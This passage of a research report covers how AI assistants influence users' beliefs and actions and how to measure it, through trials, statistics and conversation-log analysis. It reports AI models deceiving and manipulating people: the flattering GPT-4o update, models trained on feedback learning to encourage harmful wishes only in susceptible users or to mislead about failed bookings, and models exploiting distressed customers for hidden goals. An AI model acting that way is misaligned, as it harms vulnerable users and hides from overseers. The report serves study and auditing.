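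Personalization did affect people's willingness to take advice, which after the first session was 0.35 SD lower with the memory chatbot and 0.41 SD lower with the questionnaire chatbot than in the control group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them so soon, but the memory chatbot had no memories on the first day. They note in a footnote that both personalized chatbots, unlike the control chatbot, had instructions on how to personalize, which may explain the difference. A trial of memory should therefore give the control group's chatbot the same instructions.

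After the five days, the questionnaire group was also 0.29 SD more comfortable asking an expert for advice than the control group. The difference for asking friends was similar, at 0.25 SD, but was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. Akbulut and colleagues report that comfort with human advice fell in the control and memory groups. It is unclear whether the chatbot caused this decline, because every group used one.

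The trial's null results rule out only fairly large effects. Its designers chose 0.30 SD as the smallest effect they wanted to detect and aimed for 380 people per group, but got about 330. In a simple comparison of two groups of that size, a true effect of 0.034 SD would be statistically significant about 7% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected with no effect.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion* is a much larger study that estimates more precisely how much personalization adds to deliberate persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk about politics with one of 19 models. They personalized some of the models by adding the person's initial opinion and reasons to the prompt, by training the model on such data, or by using a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. On average, personalization shifted opinions by an additional 0.43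 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than 1 point. Models simply told to be persuasive shifted opinions by 8.34 points, so personalization increased the effect by about 5%.

These were single conversations, and a model that knows a few facts about someone may have less influence than one that remembers months of chats. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested memory over four weeks in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI model every weekday and randomized whether it could use their earlier chats. Memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model, or on their emotional or social health. It did shift their view of the model slightly from tool toward friend, by 3 points out of 100, and raised their impression that AI is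 conscious by 4.5 points.

The same trial separately randomized how relationship-seeking the model's behavior was, for example in expressing emotions. Relationship-seeking models changed the two ratings by 14.5 and 11 points compared with relationship-avoiding ones. An auditor who tested only memory would have missed this larger influence, which came from behavior that wasn't tailored to individual users.

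### Effects on what people do

Beliefs and behaviour need separate measurements. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could persuade people to sign real petitions, in experiments with 14,779 British adults. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, persuasion raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Giving people information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures.

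The researchers found no correlation between a strategy's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing. This is weak evidence by itself, because with only eight strategies the data are compatible with a correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. More informatively, attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. An assistant that mobilizes people who already agree with it could change an election without changing anyone's mind, and a survey of beliefs would not detect this.

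AI assistants can also influence people outside politics. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) randomly assigned some of about 4,000 Americans to talk with an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and their finances. The assistant mostly advised them to cut back on spending. The conversations changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding of economics largely unchanged.

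Using an assistant can also make people more inclined to turn to it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial in which people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Before and after, they reported whether they would choose an AI or a human to talk to about personal issues. Their preferences shifted toward AI, even among those who had not chosen it. These are stated preferences, so an auditor would also want to know whom people actually talked to in the following months.

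### How many people a trial needs

For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − R²) / δ²

where δ is the effect in SD and R² is the share of the variation in final answers that researchers can predict from information collected before the experiment. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which statisticians call 80% power.

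A trial without baseline information needs about 175 people per group to detect an effect of 0.30 SD, and about 13,600 (15.7 / 0.034²) to detect one of 0.034 SD. But political views are fairly stable, so people's earlier answers predict their later ones well. If a baseline survey explains 79% of the variation, the trial needs only 21% as many people, or about 2,850 per group. Surveying people before the experiment is much cheaper than recruiting another 10,750 per group.

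Velez and colleagues achieved about this much precision. They compared 1,154 people in the covert group with 1,412 others. A simple comparison of these groups would have had a standard error (the typical chance error in an estimate) of about 0.040 SD. Theirs was 0.018, so the variance of their estimate was (0.018 / 0.040)², or about 0.21, times that of the simple comparison. Most of the gain probably came from six earlier measures of each person's attitude to UBI. Scoring answers toward the side argued may also have helped, because it puts supporters and opponents at the same end of the scale. Even so, the trial had 80% power only for effects of about 0.05 SD or more.

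The effect of memory may be even smaller. If political opinions have an SD of 25 points, the 0.43 points that personalization added to persuasion is about 0.017 SD. Detecting an effect of this size would take roughly 53,000 people per group, or 11,000 with equally good baseline information. A provider with millions of users could easily run such a trial, but few universities could afford one.

### Designs for commercial assistants

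Testing a product that people already use avoids the artificiality of a custom platform. The table compares four ways to do it.

| Design | What it estimates | Who can run it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory switched off at random | The effect of memory, with the rest of the product unchanged | The provider, or outside researchers with volunteers | Users may know that memory is off |
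| Long holdout | The cumulative effect of a feature, or of a year's changes | The provider | People may leave the group that lacks the feature |
| Random encouragement | The effect on people who use a feature because someone encouraged them | Anyone who can contact users | It needs a very large sample |
| Staggered rollout | The effect of a launch on those who get it early | The provider, or outsiders who survey users in time | Other events may affect the groups differently |

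Researchers could run the memory experiment without the provider's help by paying volunteers to accept a random memory setting for several months and surveying all of them before and after. With existing users, this would measure only the effect of turning memory off. Measuring the effect of having memory from the start would require new users. People who know memory is off may also explain their circumstances to the assistant more often, which would restore some of the personalization.

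A holdout can capture effects that short tests miss. A feature's effects can change over time and depend on other features, according to GrowthBook's *Holdout Experiments*, a guide to the company's testing software. For recommender systems, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) calls for holdouts of at least 12 months, with published results and independent audits. Most established social platforms already have the infrastructure for randomized tests, according to Tech Policy Press' *Experiments are the best kind of transparency*. AI companies presumably do too. But usage data do not measure beliefs, so a provider would also have to survey people inside and outside the holdout, including those who have stopped using the product.

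In an encouragement design, researchers send a random half of users a message recommending a feature, such as memory, and everyone remains free to choose whether to use it. Suppose the message raises the share who use memory from 40% to 60% and average confidence in a vaccine by 0.5 points. If the message affected confidence only through memory use and did not discourage anyone from using memory, then using memory raised confidence by an average of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 points among the people the message persuaded. The effect may be different for people who would have used memory anyway.

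This design needs many more participants when take-up is low. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports an experiment that offered randomly chosen patients access to a health chatbot. Only 17% of them used it, and the estimated effects on these users were about five times as large as those on everyone offered access. For a given effect on users, a trial with 17% take-up needs about 35 times as many people as one with full take-up, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the take-up rate.

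A staggered rollout can be a true experiment if the provider randomizes who gets a feature first. Otherwise, researchers can compare the changes in two places:

effect of launch = change where the feature launched − change where it did not

If confidence rises from 60 to 64 in a country with the new feature and from 58 to 61 in one without it, the feature's estimated effect is 1 point. This estimate is correct only if confidence would have changed equally in both countries without the launch. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) recommends studying real changes in memory policy in a similar way. Google excluded several European countries from its worldwide launch of Personal Intelligence, which made such a comparison possible, but only for researchers who had surveyed users before the launch.

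### Two readings of the small effects

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise argues that using persuasive ability to influence people in the real world may be harder than it seems. The UBI experiment is good evidence for this because its designers did so much to help the assistant succeed. They picked a topic on which few people have firm views, paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, and steered them toward economic subjects. In ordinary use, people rarely ask a chatbot how to vote, and a company whose assistant argued more forcefully would be easier to catch.

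The other reading is that eight weeks on one topic is too little to reveal slow change. Whether small effects add up depends on how fast they fade. In the third of the four weeks before the UBI experiment, Velez and colleagues randomly instructed each participant's assistant either to present social media as good for mental health or to discuss it in a balanced way. The first instruction moved attitudes by 0.17 SD compared with the second, but only 0.03 SD remained nine weeks after the researchers removed both instructions. At that rate of loss, about 19% a week, 43% of the effect would remain after four weeks, close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found for political persuasion.

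If the covert arguments about UBI shifted attitudes by the same small amount every week and the effect faded at that rate, the total shift would level off at about 0.04 SD, however long the campaign lasted. If the effect didn't fade, the shift would reach 0.22 SD after a year. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks after the first, which could have shown how long the effect lasted, but they cancelled it because the initial effect was so small. Their weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect, although nearly half of the people who encountered UBI did so for the first time in the last three weeks.

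Kirk and colleagues found evidence that the effects of AI models on people can grow or shrink over time. Belief that AI is actually conscious was 4.9 points higher after a month with a relationship-seeking model than after a month with a relationship-avoiding one. After a single conversation, the difference was under 1 point and not statistically significant. But people's preference for talking to the relationship-seeking models shrank from 11 points to 4 over the month.

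On balance, the fear that a company could change many minds on an issue with a hidden instruction looks exaggerated, at least for instructions this restrained. The results are less reassuring about ordinary personalized assistants, because simulated tests suggest that memory often makes a model agree with its user, whereas the UBI assistant did the opposite. None of these trials randomized memory in a commercial assistant that people already used, or followed its effects for a year.

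### Consent and deception

Researchers who study covert persuasion cannot tell participants everything in advance. Velez and colleagues told participants that they might encounter persuasive information, but not on which subject. Even this warning may have made them more guarded than ordinary users. In Google DeepMind's study, participants thought the questionnaire was only an eligibility check and a bonus depended on their performance, though everyone received the full amount. The researchers explained the study afterwards and let participants request the deletion of their data. In an earlier pilot, the chatbot sometimes escalated emotional conversations, and the researchers corrected this before the main trial.

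It is not clear how much the results would change if researchers were more open with participants. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people had read that it was biased against their side. But in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory about as much when they were told it would try to change their minds as when they were not. Only 132 people received that warning, enough to detect a halving of the effect but not a small loss. The two results are compatible, because people may accept arguments from an AI with a stated goal but distrust one they consider hostile. Researchers could measure the effect of disclosure in their own trial by randomizing what the consent form reveals.

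Withholding details from volunteers is different from experimenting on people who never agreed to take part. *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI’s quiet power to persuade* (Gülen, 2025) describes how researchers used AI-written comments to try to change the minds of people on a Reddit forum. These people did not know about the experiment, so they could not refuse or withdraw.

People may write differently if they agree in advance to share their chats, because they expect someone to read them. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned people to use the companion app Replika or play word games, and asked for the chat logs only at the end. Participants could then decide whether to share the logs, knowing what they had written.

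Explaining the experiment afterwards is especially important if the AI may have misled people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, so researchers should correct false claims as well as reveal the study's purpose. Some effects are harder to undo. In the petition experiments, people had already submitted their names and email addresses to the campaigns when researchers explained the study.

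An explanation also limits what researchers can learn later, because any follow-up survey will measure the explanation's effects too. Researchers may have to choose between correcting beliefs promptly and finding out how long the influence lasts. A trial that compares memory on with memory off largely avoids this conflict. Both are ordinary settings, so researchers can describe them openly from the start and withhold only which beliefs they are most interested in.

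## Harms that an average conceals: subgroups, targeting and spread between users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. Yet the update had looked good in most of the company's tests, including a trial with a small number of users, who liked it.

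According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the trial used aggregate measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and trusted the users' approval. The update had also added a training reward based on thumbs ratings, and OpenAI thinks that this and other changes weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. A user who enjoys bad advice counts as satisfied in both training and testing, so the trial was unlikely to expose the problem.

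An average rating also cannot show whether an update seriously harms a few people, because such harm may barely change the average. OpenAI wrote that memory had worsened the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but that it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a harm to one user in a thousand would have affected 500,000 people. OpenAI has since promised to let testers' concerns block a launch even when user trials look good.

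### Training that singles out a minority

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how training on users' approval can harm a minority. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for people tempted by drugs, theft or violence. Most of the simulated users rewarded sound advice, but some rewarded encouragement of their harmful wishes. Even when only 2% rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from details about their character. It encouraged them and gave the other 98% appropriate advice.

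If the model could not tell the two groups apart, encouraging drug use would please 2% of users and lose the approval of the rest. Once it can tell them apart, it can encourage drug use only in the minority, however small, without losing anyone else's approval. An assistant's memory could provide the information needed to distinguish the groups.

Standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks did not detect the change; the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as before training. Adding safety examples to the training data improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. The researchers also had another AI remove harmful conversations from that data. This helped in some settings, but in a travel-booking task the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly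 warns that training models to give true answers can reward subtler deception.

Williams and colleagues simulated all their users and described the susceptible ones in ways that implied they were gullible or overdependent, although the result also held without such descriptions. The study therefore shows that ordinary feedback training can produce targeting, but it does not measure how often this happens in commercial products.

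Later work suggests that most people reward flattery only weakly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three datasets in which people had chosen between AI answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often largest when the user was right. This makes it less likely that human feedback teaches models to flatter everyone, but targeted flattery needs only a small minority who reward it, and an average over all raters reveals little about that minority.

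The same study tested 14 models on messages from invented users. Adding a one-paragraph user profile before the message made every model more likely to endorse claims that called for correction. The increase averaged 7 percentage points and ranged from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Even without a profile, the models wrongly agreed with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% from users who seemed open to it, a difference that an average across users would hide.

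Targeting can also come from a company's instructions. In Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, 15 models played customer-service assistants with a hidden goal of promoting an option they would not otherwise have recommended. The researchers wrote pairs of customer messages that differed by one sentence, such as whether money was extremely tight or not an issue. They counted replies that used the customer's situation as a reason to take the promoted option, and calculated

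targeting = (rate with goal − rate without goal, for vulnerable customers) − (the same difference for the matched customers)

Twelve of the 15 models exploited customers' distress or financial strain. When the nine open models had a goal but no instruction to hide it, targeting was 10.4 percentage points for financial strain and 6.7 for distress. It was −3.4 points for customers who said they did not understand the subject, meaning the models exploited them less than knowledgeable customers. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol almost never promoted the hidden goal.

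These measurements capture exposure, not influence. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask chatbots for everyday advice, with hidden incentives in most conditions. As in Google DeepMind's studies of manipulation, the text was a poor guide to influence. Scores from existing detection methods did not track how far people's beliefs moved. To find out whom an assistant harms, auditors have to measure outcomes for different kinds of people.

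### Finding the people whom an average leaves out

Suppose an assistant lowers the wellbeing of 2% of its users by 1 SD and raises everyone else's by 0.02 SD. The mean effect is

0.02 × (−1) + 0.98 × 0.02 = −0.0004 SD

A randomized trial would need about 98 million people per group to detect this mean effect, and even then the estimate would be close to zero. Comparing the spread of outcomes between groups is hardly more useful, because the variance rises by only about 2% if the effects are unrelated to users' initial wellbeing.

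If the auditor knows which 2% of users are at risk, the harm is easy to detect. Detecting an effect of 1 SD requires only 16 people per group, and a random sample of 1,600 users would include about 32 who are at risk.

The auditor usually has only a rough marker of who is harmed. Suppose a question about recent distress picks out 10% of users, including all of the 2% who are harmed. A fifth of this group loses 1 SD and the rest gain 0.02 SD, so the average change is −0.184 SD. Detecting this takes about 920 distressed users, half with the assistant and half on the baseline. A random sample would need 9,200 users to include that many distressed users, so it is cheaper to recruit them separately, which statisticians call oversampling. Any estimate for all users then has to weight the groups by their true shares.

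An assistant can harm some users even when it gives everyone the same advice. For example, advice to build up savings before paying off a loan could ruin some people even if it suits others. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, had an AI judge rate the safety of health and financial advice from three leading models. Without information about the user, the judge rated the answers about 5 out of 7, or "safe". When told that the user was highly vulnerable, for example because of debt, illness and isolation together, it rated the same answers about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". No panel of human experts checked the ratings, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

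Auditors should name the subgroups before they see the results, because anyone who searches through enough groups will find one that seems harmed. With 20 independent subgroups and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% for each test. Keeping the same power then takes about 1.9 times as many people.

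A less strict method, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. The auditor ranks the p-values (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect) from smallest to largest. With 20 tests and a 5% limit, the threshold is 0.0025 for the smallest p-value and rises by 0.0025 for each one after it. The auditor finds the largest p-value that is below its threshold and counts that result, and all those with smaller p-values, as findings. If the three smallest are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.007 and the rest are large, all three count as findings under this method, but only the first does under the simple correction. For a safety audit, the less strict method is usually better for deciding which groups to study further, since missing a real harm can be worse than checking a false one.

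A list of subgroups made in advance can miss the ones that are harmed. Few auditors would have guessed that models exploit ignorance less than knowledge, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people who know a lot about AI are just as likely to be deceived by it. Auditors can therefore also use an algorithm to search for combinations of traits, measured before the experiment, that predict a harmful effect. They should run the search on half of the participants and test its predictions on the other half, because a pattern that arose by chance will probably not recur.

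Such predictions also give a minimum for the average harm to the worst-affected users. *Treatment Effect Risk* (2022), also by Kallus, measures risk as the average effect on the worst-affected share of people. An experiment cannot measure this average directly, but the worst-affected users must do at least as badly, on average, as an equal share of users chosen by predicted effect. In the example, the predicted effect based on the distress question is −0.184 SD for every distressed user. The auditor can conclude that the worst-affected 2% lose at least 0.184 SD on average, although the true figure is 1 SD. Better information about users would bring the minimum closer to the true figure.

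### How effects reach the control group

All of these calculations assume that an assistant affects only its user, but users talk to friends, vote and write things that others read. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) concerns an indirect effect of this kind, because a user who becomes less willing to consider others may treat them worse, even if those people don't use AI.

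Spillover from users to other people can make an assistant's influence look too small. Suppose confidence in a vaccine is 60 in a town where nobody has the assistant. Using it adds 4 points, and hearing from others who use it adds up to 4 more, in proportion to the share of the town that has it. If researchers give it to a random half of the town, users end up at 60 + 4 + 2 = 66 and the control group at 62. The difference is 4 points, but giving the assistant to everyone would raise confidence by 8, from 60 to 68. Spillover can also make the influence look too large, for instance if users irritate their friends and push them toward the opposite view.

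Participants in the eight-week experiment on universal basic income were spread across three states, so few of them can have known each other. This protected the control group from influence spreading between participants, but the experiment therefore did not test what happens when an assistant influences a whole community at once.

*Directional AI Advice* tested for spillover in a Chinese hospital. The researchers randomly chose which physicians would see patients with access to a chatbot, then offered access to a random half of those physicians' patients. Patients without access got the same treatment whether or not their physician also saw patients who had it, so the physicians apparently had not changed their habits. However, take-up was 17%, so only about one in 12 of these physicians' patients had consulted the chatbot, and the result is weak evidence about what would happen if most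 patients did.

### Randomizing schools, towns and friendship networks

Researchers can protect the control group from spillover by randomizing whole communities whose members mostly influence each other. *Estimating Treatment and Spillover Effects with the Ego-Cluster Experimental Design* (2026) describes an anti-conflict program in New Jersey middle schools. Researchers randomly chose half of 56 schools to host the program, and then randomly chose half of the eligible students in those schools to take part. Comparing the other eligible students in these schools with similar students in the schools without the program gives an estimate of spillover. The network data the study examined contained no friendships between schools, but friendships and online contacts would connect most towns.

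Where a company knows who interacts with whom, it can randomize groups of friends. Min, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing*, did this at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. They used follows, comments, likes, shares and messages to sort users into clusters with few ties between them, then randomized whole clusters. In a test of a sharing feature, this method revealed an effect that spillover had hidden when they randomized individual users. Providers of AI assistants usually lack such data because their users talk to the assistant and not to each other, so randomizing whole schools, workplaces or towns is more practical for them.

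Researchers can also measure how spillover grows by varying the share of people treated in each community, which is called a randomized saturation design. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (2026) discusses a cash-transfer experiment in Malawi that treated 0, 33, 66 or 100% of eligible people in different areas. In the vaccine example, the spillover would be the rise in the average among people without the assistant, from 60 in towns where nobody has it to 61.3 where a third have it and 62.6 where 66% do. Without the intermediate towns, researchers could estimate the total effect of giving everyone the assistant, but not how much of it came through other people.

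Randomizing communities usually costs precision, because neighbours tend to have similar views for reasons unrelated to the assistant. A trial needs more people by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of participants per community and r is the share of the variance in outcomes that lies between communities. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* calculates a design effect of 1.95 for 20 students per school and an r of 0.05. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* says r is mostly between 0 and 0.20 in education. The table applies the design effect to a trial that would need about 1,570 people per group to detect an effect of 0.1 SD if it randomized individuals.

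| Participants per community | r | Design effect | People per group | Communities per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 | 1.19 | 1,870 | 94 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 1.95 | 3,060 | 153 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 5.99 | 9,390 | 19 |
| 500 | 0.05 | 25.95 | 40,690 | 82 |

Surveying more people in each town soon stops helping, because a town can't provide more information than 1/r independent people, which is 20 if r is 0.05. The trial would therefore need at least 79 towns per group even if every resident answered. Surveying people before the trial as well recovers some of the lost precision.

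Clustering can even improve precision when researchers want to estimate what would happen if everyone had the assistant. In the school data, students had 11 friends on average. If researchers treated a random half of individual students, only about one in 2,000 students with 11 friends would have all their friends treated, so the trial would include almost nobody in the situation it was meant to predict. In simulations based on these data, randomizing clusters estimated the effect of treating everyone more precisely than randomizing individuals did.

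Randomizing towns cannot prevent spillover through the model itself. If a provider trains its next update on ratings from users in the treated towns, users in the control towns will get that update too. An auditor would have to ask the provider to keep participants' ratings out of training until the trial ends.

### An experiment with bots in small networks

*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* studied influence among people who could see each other's views. Around the 2024 US election, 1,265 people joined live online sessions of 10 to 28 participants. They rated a political statement on a five-point scale, saw three responses to it and could then revise their rating. In the control condition, all three responses came from other participants. In the treatment condition, one came from a bot that knew whether the statement was true and tailored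 its argument to the reader. Participants then chose three of six sources to follow, and the process repeated for three rounds.

Ratings moved toward the truth by an average of 0.35 points with the bots and 0.10 without them. The published margins of error were calculated as if participants were independent, although people in a session saw each other's answers. With 19 people per session and a within-session correlation of 0.05, the design effect would be 1.9 and the margins should be about 38% wider. The difference between 0.35 and 0.10 would still be far larger than chance could explain. But the experiment had no unpersonalized bot for comparison, so it does not show whether tailoring the arguments helped.

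The bots may also have changed whom people listened to. Of the participants with a bot, 70% chose to follow it at least once. They also seemed to follow humans who were more accurate, whose ratings were off by 1.55 points on average, compared with 2.02 in the control condition.

This last result is doubtful because the researchers left out the most accurate source each person followed in a round. That source was the bot for anyone who followed it and a human for everyone else, so the control group's average always excluded each person's best human source. If human errors were spread evenly over the five possible values from 0 to 4 and people chose at random, this step alone would give the remaining sources an average error of 2.6 in the control condition and 2.0 for people who followed the bot. This could explain much of the reported gap.

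### When one model pushes everyone the same way

Personalized errors can cancel out across a population, but an error in the underlying model may not. Suppose an assistant shifts user i's opinion by

c + eᵢ

where c is the same for everyone and eᵢ varies independently around zero. If the individual shifts have an SD of 10 points, their average over a million users will typically be only 10/√1,000,000 = 0.01 points from zero. A shared shift of 0.5 points remains 0.5 points, however many users there are. In an election, a shared bias that moved 0.5% of voters from one candidate to another would change the margin by a full percentage point.

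The hospital experiment is an example outside politics. The chatbot tailored its guidance to each patient's symptoms, but it attached warnings to about 70% of its general mentions of medication, while recommending diagnostic tests without reservations 94.5% of the time. Offering patients the chatbot lowered the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share that included a test by 2.7 points, from 23%. The study links this pattern to developers' concern about legal liability, which would mean that a design decision made for legal reasons changed patients' care. Fewer prescriptions may still have been good for these patients, since the decline came partly from antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicines, which physicians often overprescribe.

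A bias shared by all users cancels out when an auditor compares memory on with memory off. Auditors can find it more easily in the assistant's answers, because they can repeat a question thousands of times and compare the results with expert advice or another company's model. Its effect on beliefs is much harder to detect. Without baseline information, a trial comparing users with people who had no assistant would need about 39,000 people per group to detect a shared shift of 0.02 SD.

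A shared source also makes agreement between people less informative. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models people who judge a news story one after another, each seeing the same AI verdict and the judgments of those before them. If the AI is right 80% of the time and each person's own impression is right 70% of the time, the first person does best to follow the AI even when their impression differs. The next person is in the same position, so a thousand people may agree without adding any evidence to the AI's verdict. Data from an earlier experiment showed real people to be more independent than those in the model. The average person gave the AI less weight than their own impression, but as much weight as three to six other people's judgments.

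In simulations, Lu and colleagues found that giving different people different AI verdicts helped preserve independent judgment in the crowd. Personalization would have this effect only if it also made the errors differ, and two tailored answers from one model can share the same bias. Using models from several companies would help more, but those models can share weaknesses too. For example, the 14 models that became more agreeable when they had a user's profile came from five companies.

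## Learning from conversation logs without reading them

Most of the evidence so far comes from invented users or from people who knew they were in a study. A provider's conversation logs record what ordinary users ask an assistant, in their own words, and what it answers. The logs are also large enough to include rare cases, such as an update that harms one user in a thousand.

Outside researchers have no comparable data. The public collection WildChat holds a million ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share between April 2023 and May 2024, according to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026). LMSYS-Chat-1M, which is similar in size, includes limited information about its users. Neither is a good sample of ordinary use. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) found that WildChat contains many requests to write prompts for image generators, while LMSYS users more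 often test what a model can and will do.

Researchers can also ask people to donate their chat exports. Zaman and Hoque obtained 179,057 conversations this way, with a median of 75 per user. These exports let researchers follow each person's use over time, but only for people willing to share their chats.

Providers have full conversation logs, but the logs contain things users said in confidence, and no team could read millions of messages a day. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore have AI models read a sample of chats, and their researchers see only the resulting statistics and summaries.

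### How Clio turns chats into statistics

Anthropic's system, Clio (since renamed Anthropic Insights), starts with a model that reads each chat in the sample and answers questions about it, such as what task the user wants done. The model has instructions to leave out private information. If a user describes a mole on their arm and asks whether to see a doctor, the answer might be "asks whether a skin change needs medical attention". Ordinary software records simpler attributes, such as the number of messages.

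The software next groups similar chats. It converts each answer into a list of numbers, as a memory system does to search old chats, and groups the lists with a method called k-means. K-means places a chosen number of centres among the lists and assigns each list to the nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average of its lists and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

Clio then drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A model reads examples from each remaining group and writes a title and a description, again without private details. Finally, a model removes any group whose description still contains private information. Analysts can browse the groups that are left, from broad categories such as writing assistance to narrow ones such as help with a dark comedy. These safeguards make leaks less likely but offer no formal guarantee.

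Tamkin and colleagues tested the system on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they knew. It put 94% in the correct category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a provider could easily afford to repeat the analysis every month.

The 94% applies only to topics. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the test did not cover questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions, which matter more for a study of influence. It also says that a model will find a problem in every chat if the question calls for one, and that the descriptions tend to exaggerate, so agreeing with a user may be described as "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same data produce different groups. Anthropic therefore recommends using the groups to learn what kinds of problem occur, and fixed categories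 to count them.

OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used AI models to sort messages from more than a million conversations into categories fixed in advance. According to the United Nations University, software first removed personal information, and researchers worked in a secure "data clean room" where they could run only approved queries, which returned results for groups of at least 100 users. The researchers also used the clean room to relate the kinds of messages people sent to their employment and education.

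Fixed categories make months comparable, but they cover only what someone thought to look for. Clio's groups can reveal something unexpected. But both methods hide small groups, so neither is likely to show a harm that affects only a handful of people.

### A week of conversations with Claude

The study most relevant to influence is *Who's in Charge?*, in which Sharma and colleagues analysed 1,499,397 conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. A small model removed chats that had little to do with the subject, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then assessed these for three risks: that the user would form distorted beliefs, hand over moral judgments to the assistant, or let it take over personal decisions. It rated each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe.

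The potential for distorted beliefs was severe in 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1,140. In a severe case, an assistant might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot. The researchers found signs that beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048% of conversations, such as a user acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had supported. They found signs of distorted personal decisions in 0.018%, and these users often said they regretted sending a message Claude had written.

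The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use. A provider could therefore lower its overall rate just by attracting more programmers.

In a separate set of rated chats, users tended to approve of risky conversations even when they appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Chats in which people had acted against their own values got fewer thumbs-up ratings than average, probably because many of these users had noticed the mistake. User ratings may therefore reveal only the harm that people recognize. They also cannot show whether users would have preferred a more careful answer, because users never saw one.

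### How classifier errors distort a rare rate

When a problem is rare, even a very accurate classifier can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Let p be the true share of conversations with the problem. The sensitivity s is the share of these that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate f is the share of all other conversations that it flags by mistake. Then

observed share = s × p + f × (1 − p)

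and solving for p gives

p = (observed share − f) / (s − f)

With an observed share of 0.076%, an assumed sensitivity of 80% and an assumed false-positive rate of 0.05%, the true share is (0.076 − 0.05) / (80 − 0.05), or about 0.033%. Even with that low false-positive rate, about 750 of the 1,140 flagged conversations, or two thirds, would be false alarms. The other 390 would be real cases, and the classifier would have missed about 100 more.

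| Assumed false-positive rate | True share | False alarms among flagged chats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.095% | 0 |
| 0.02% | 0.070% | 26% |
| 0.05% | 0.033% | 66% |
| 0.07% | 0.008% | 92% |

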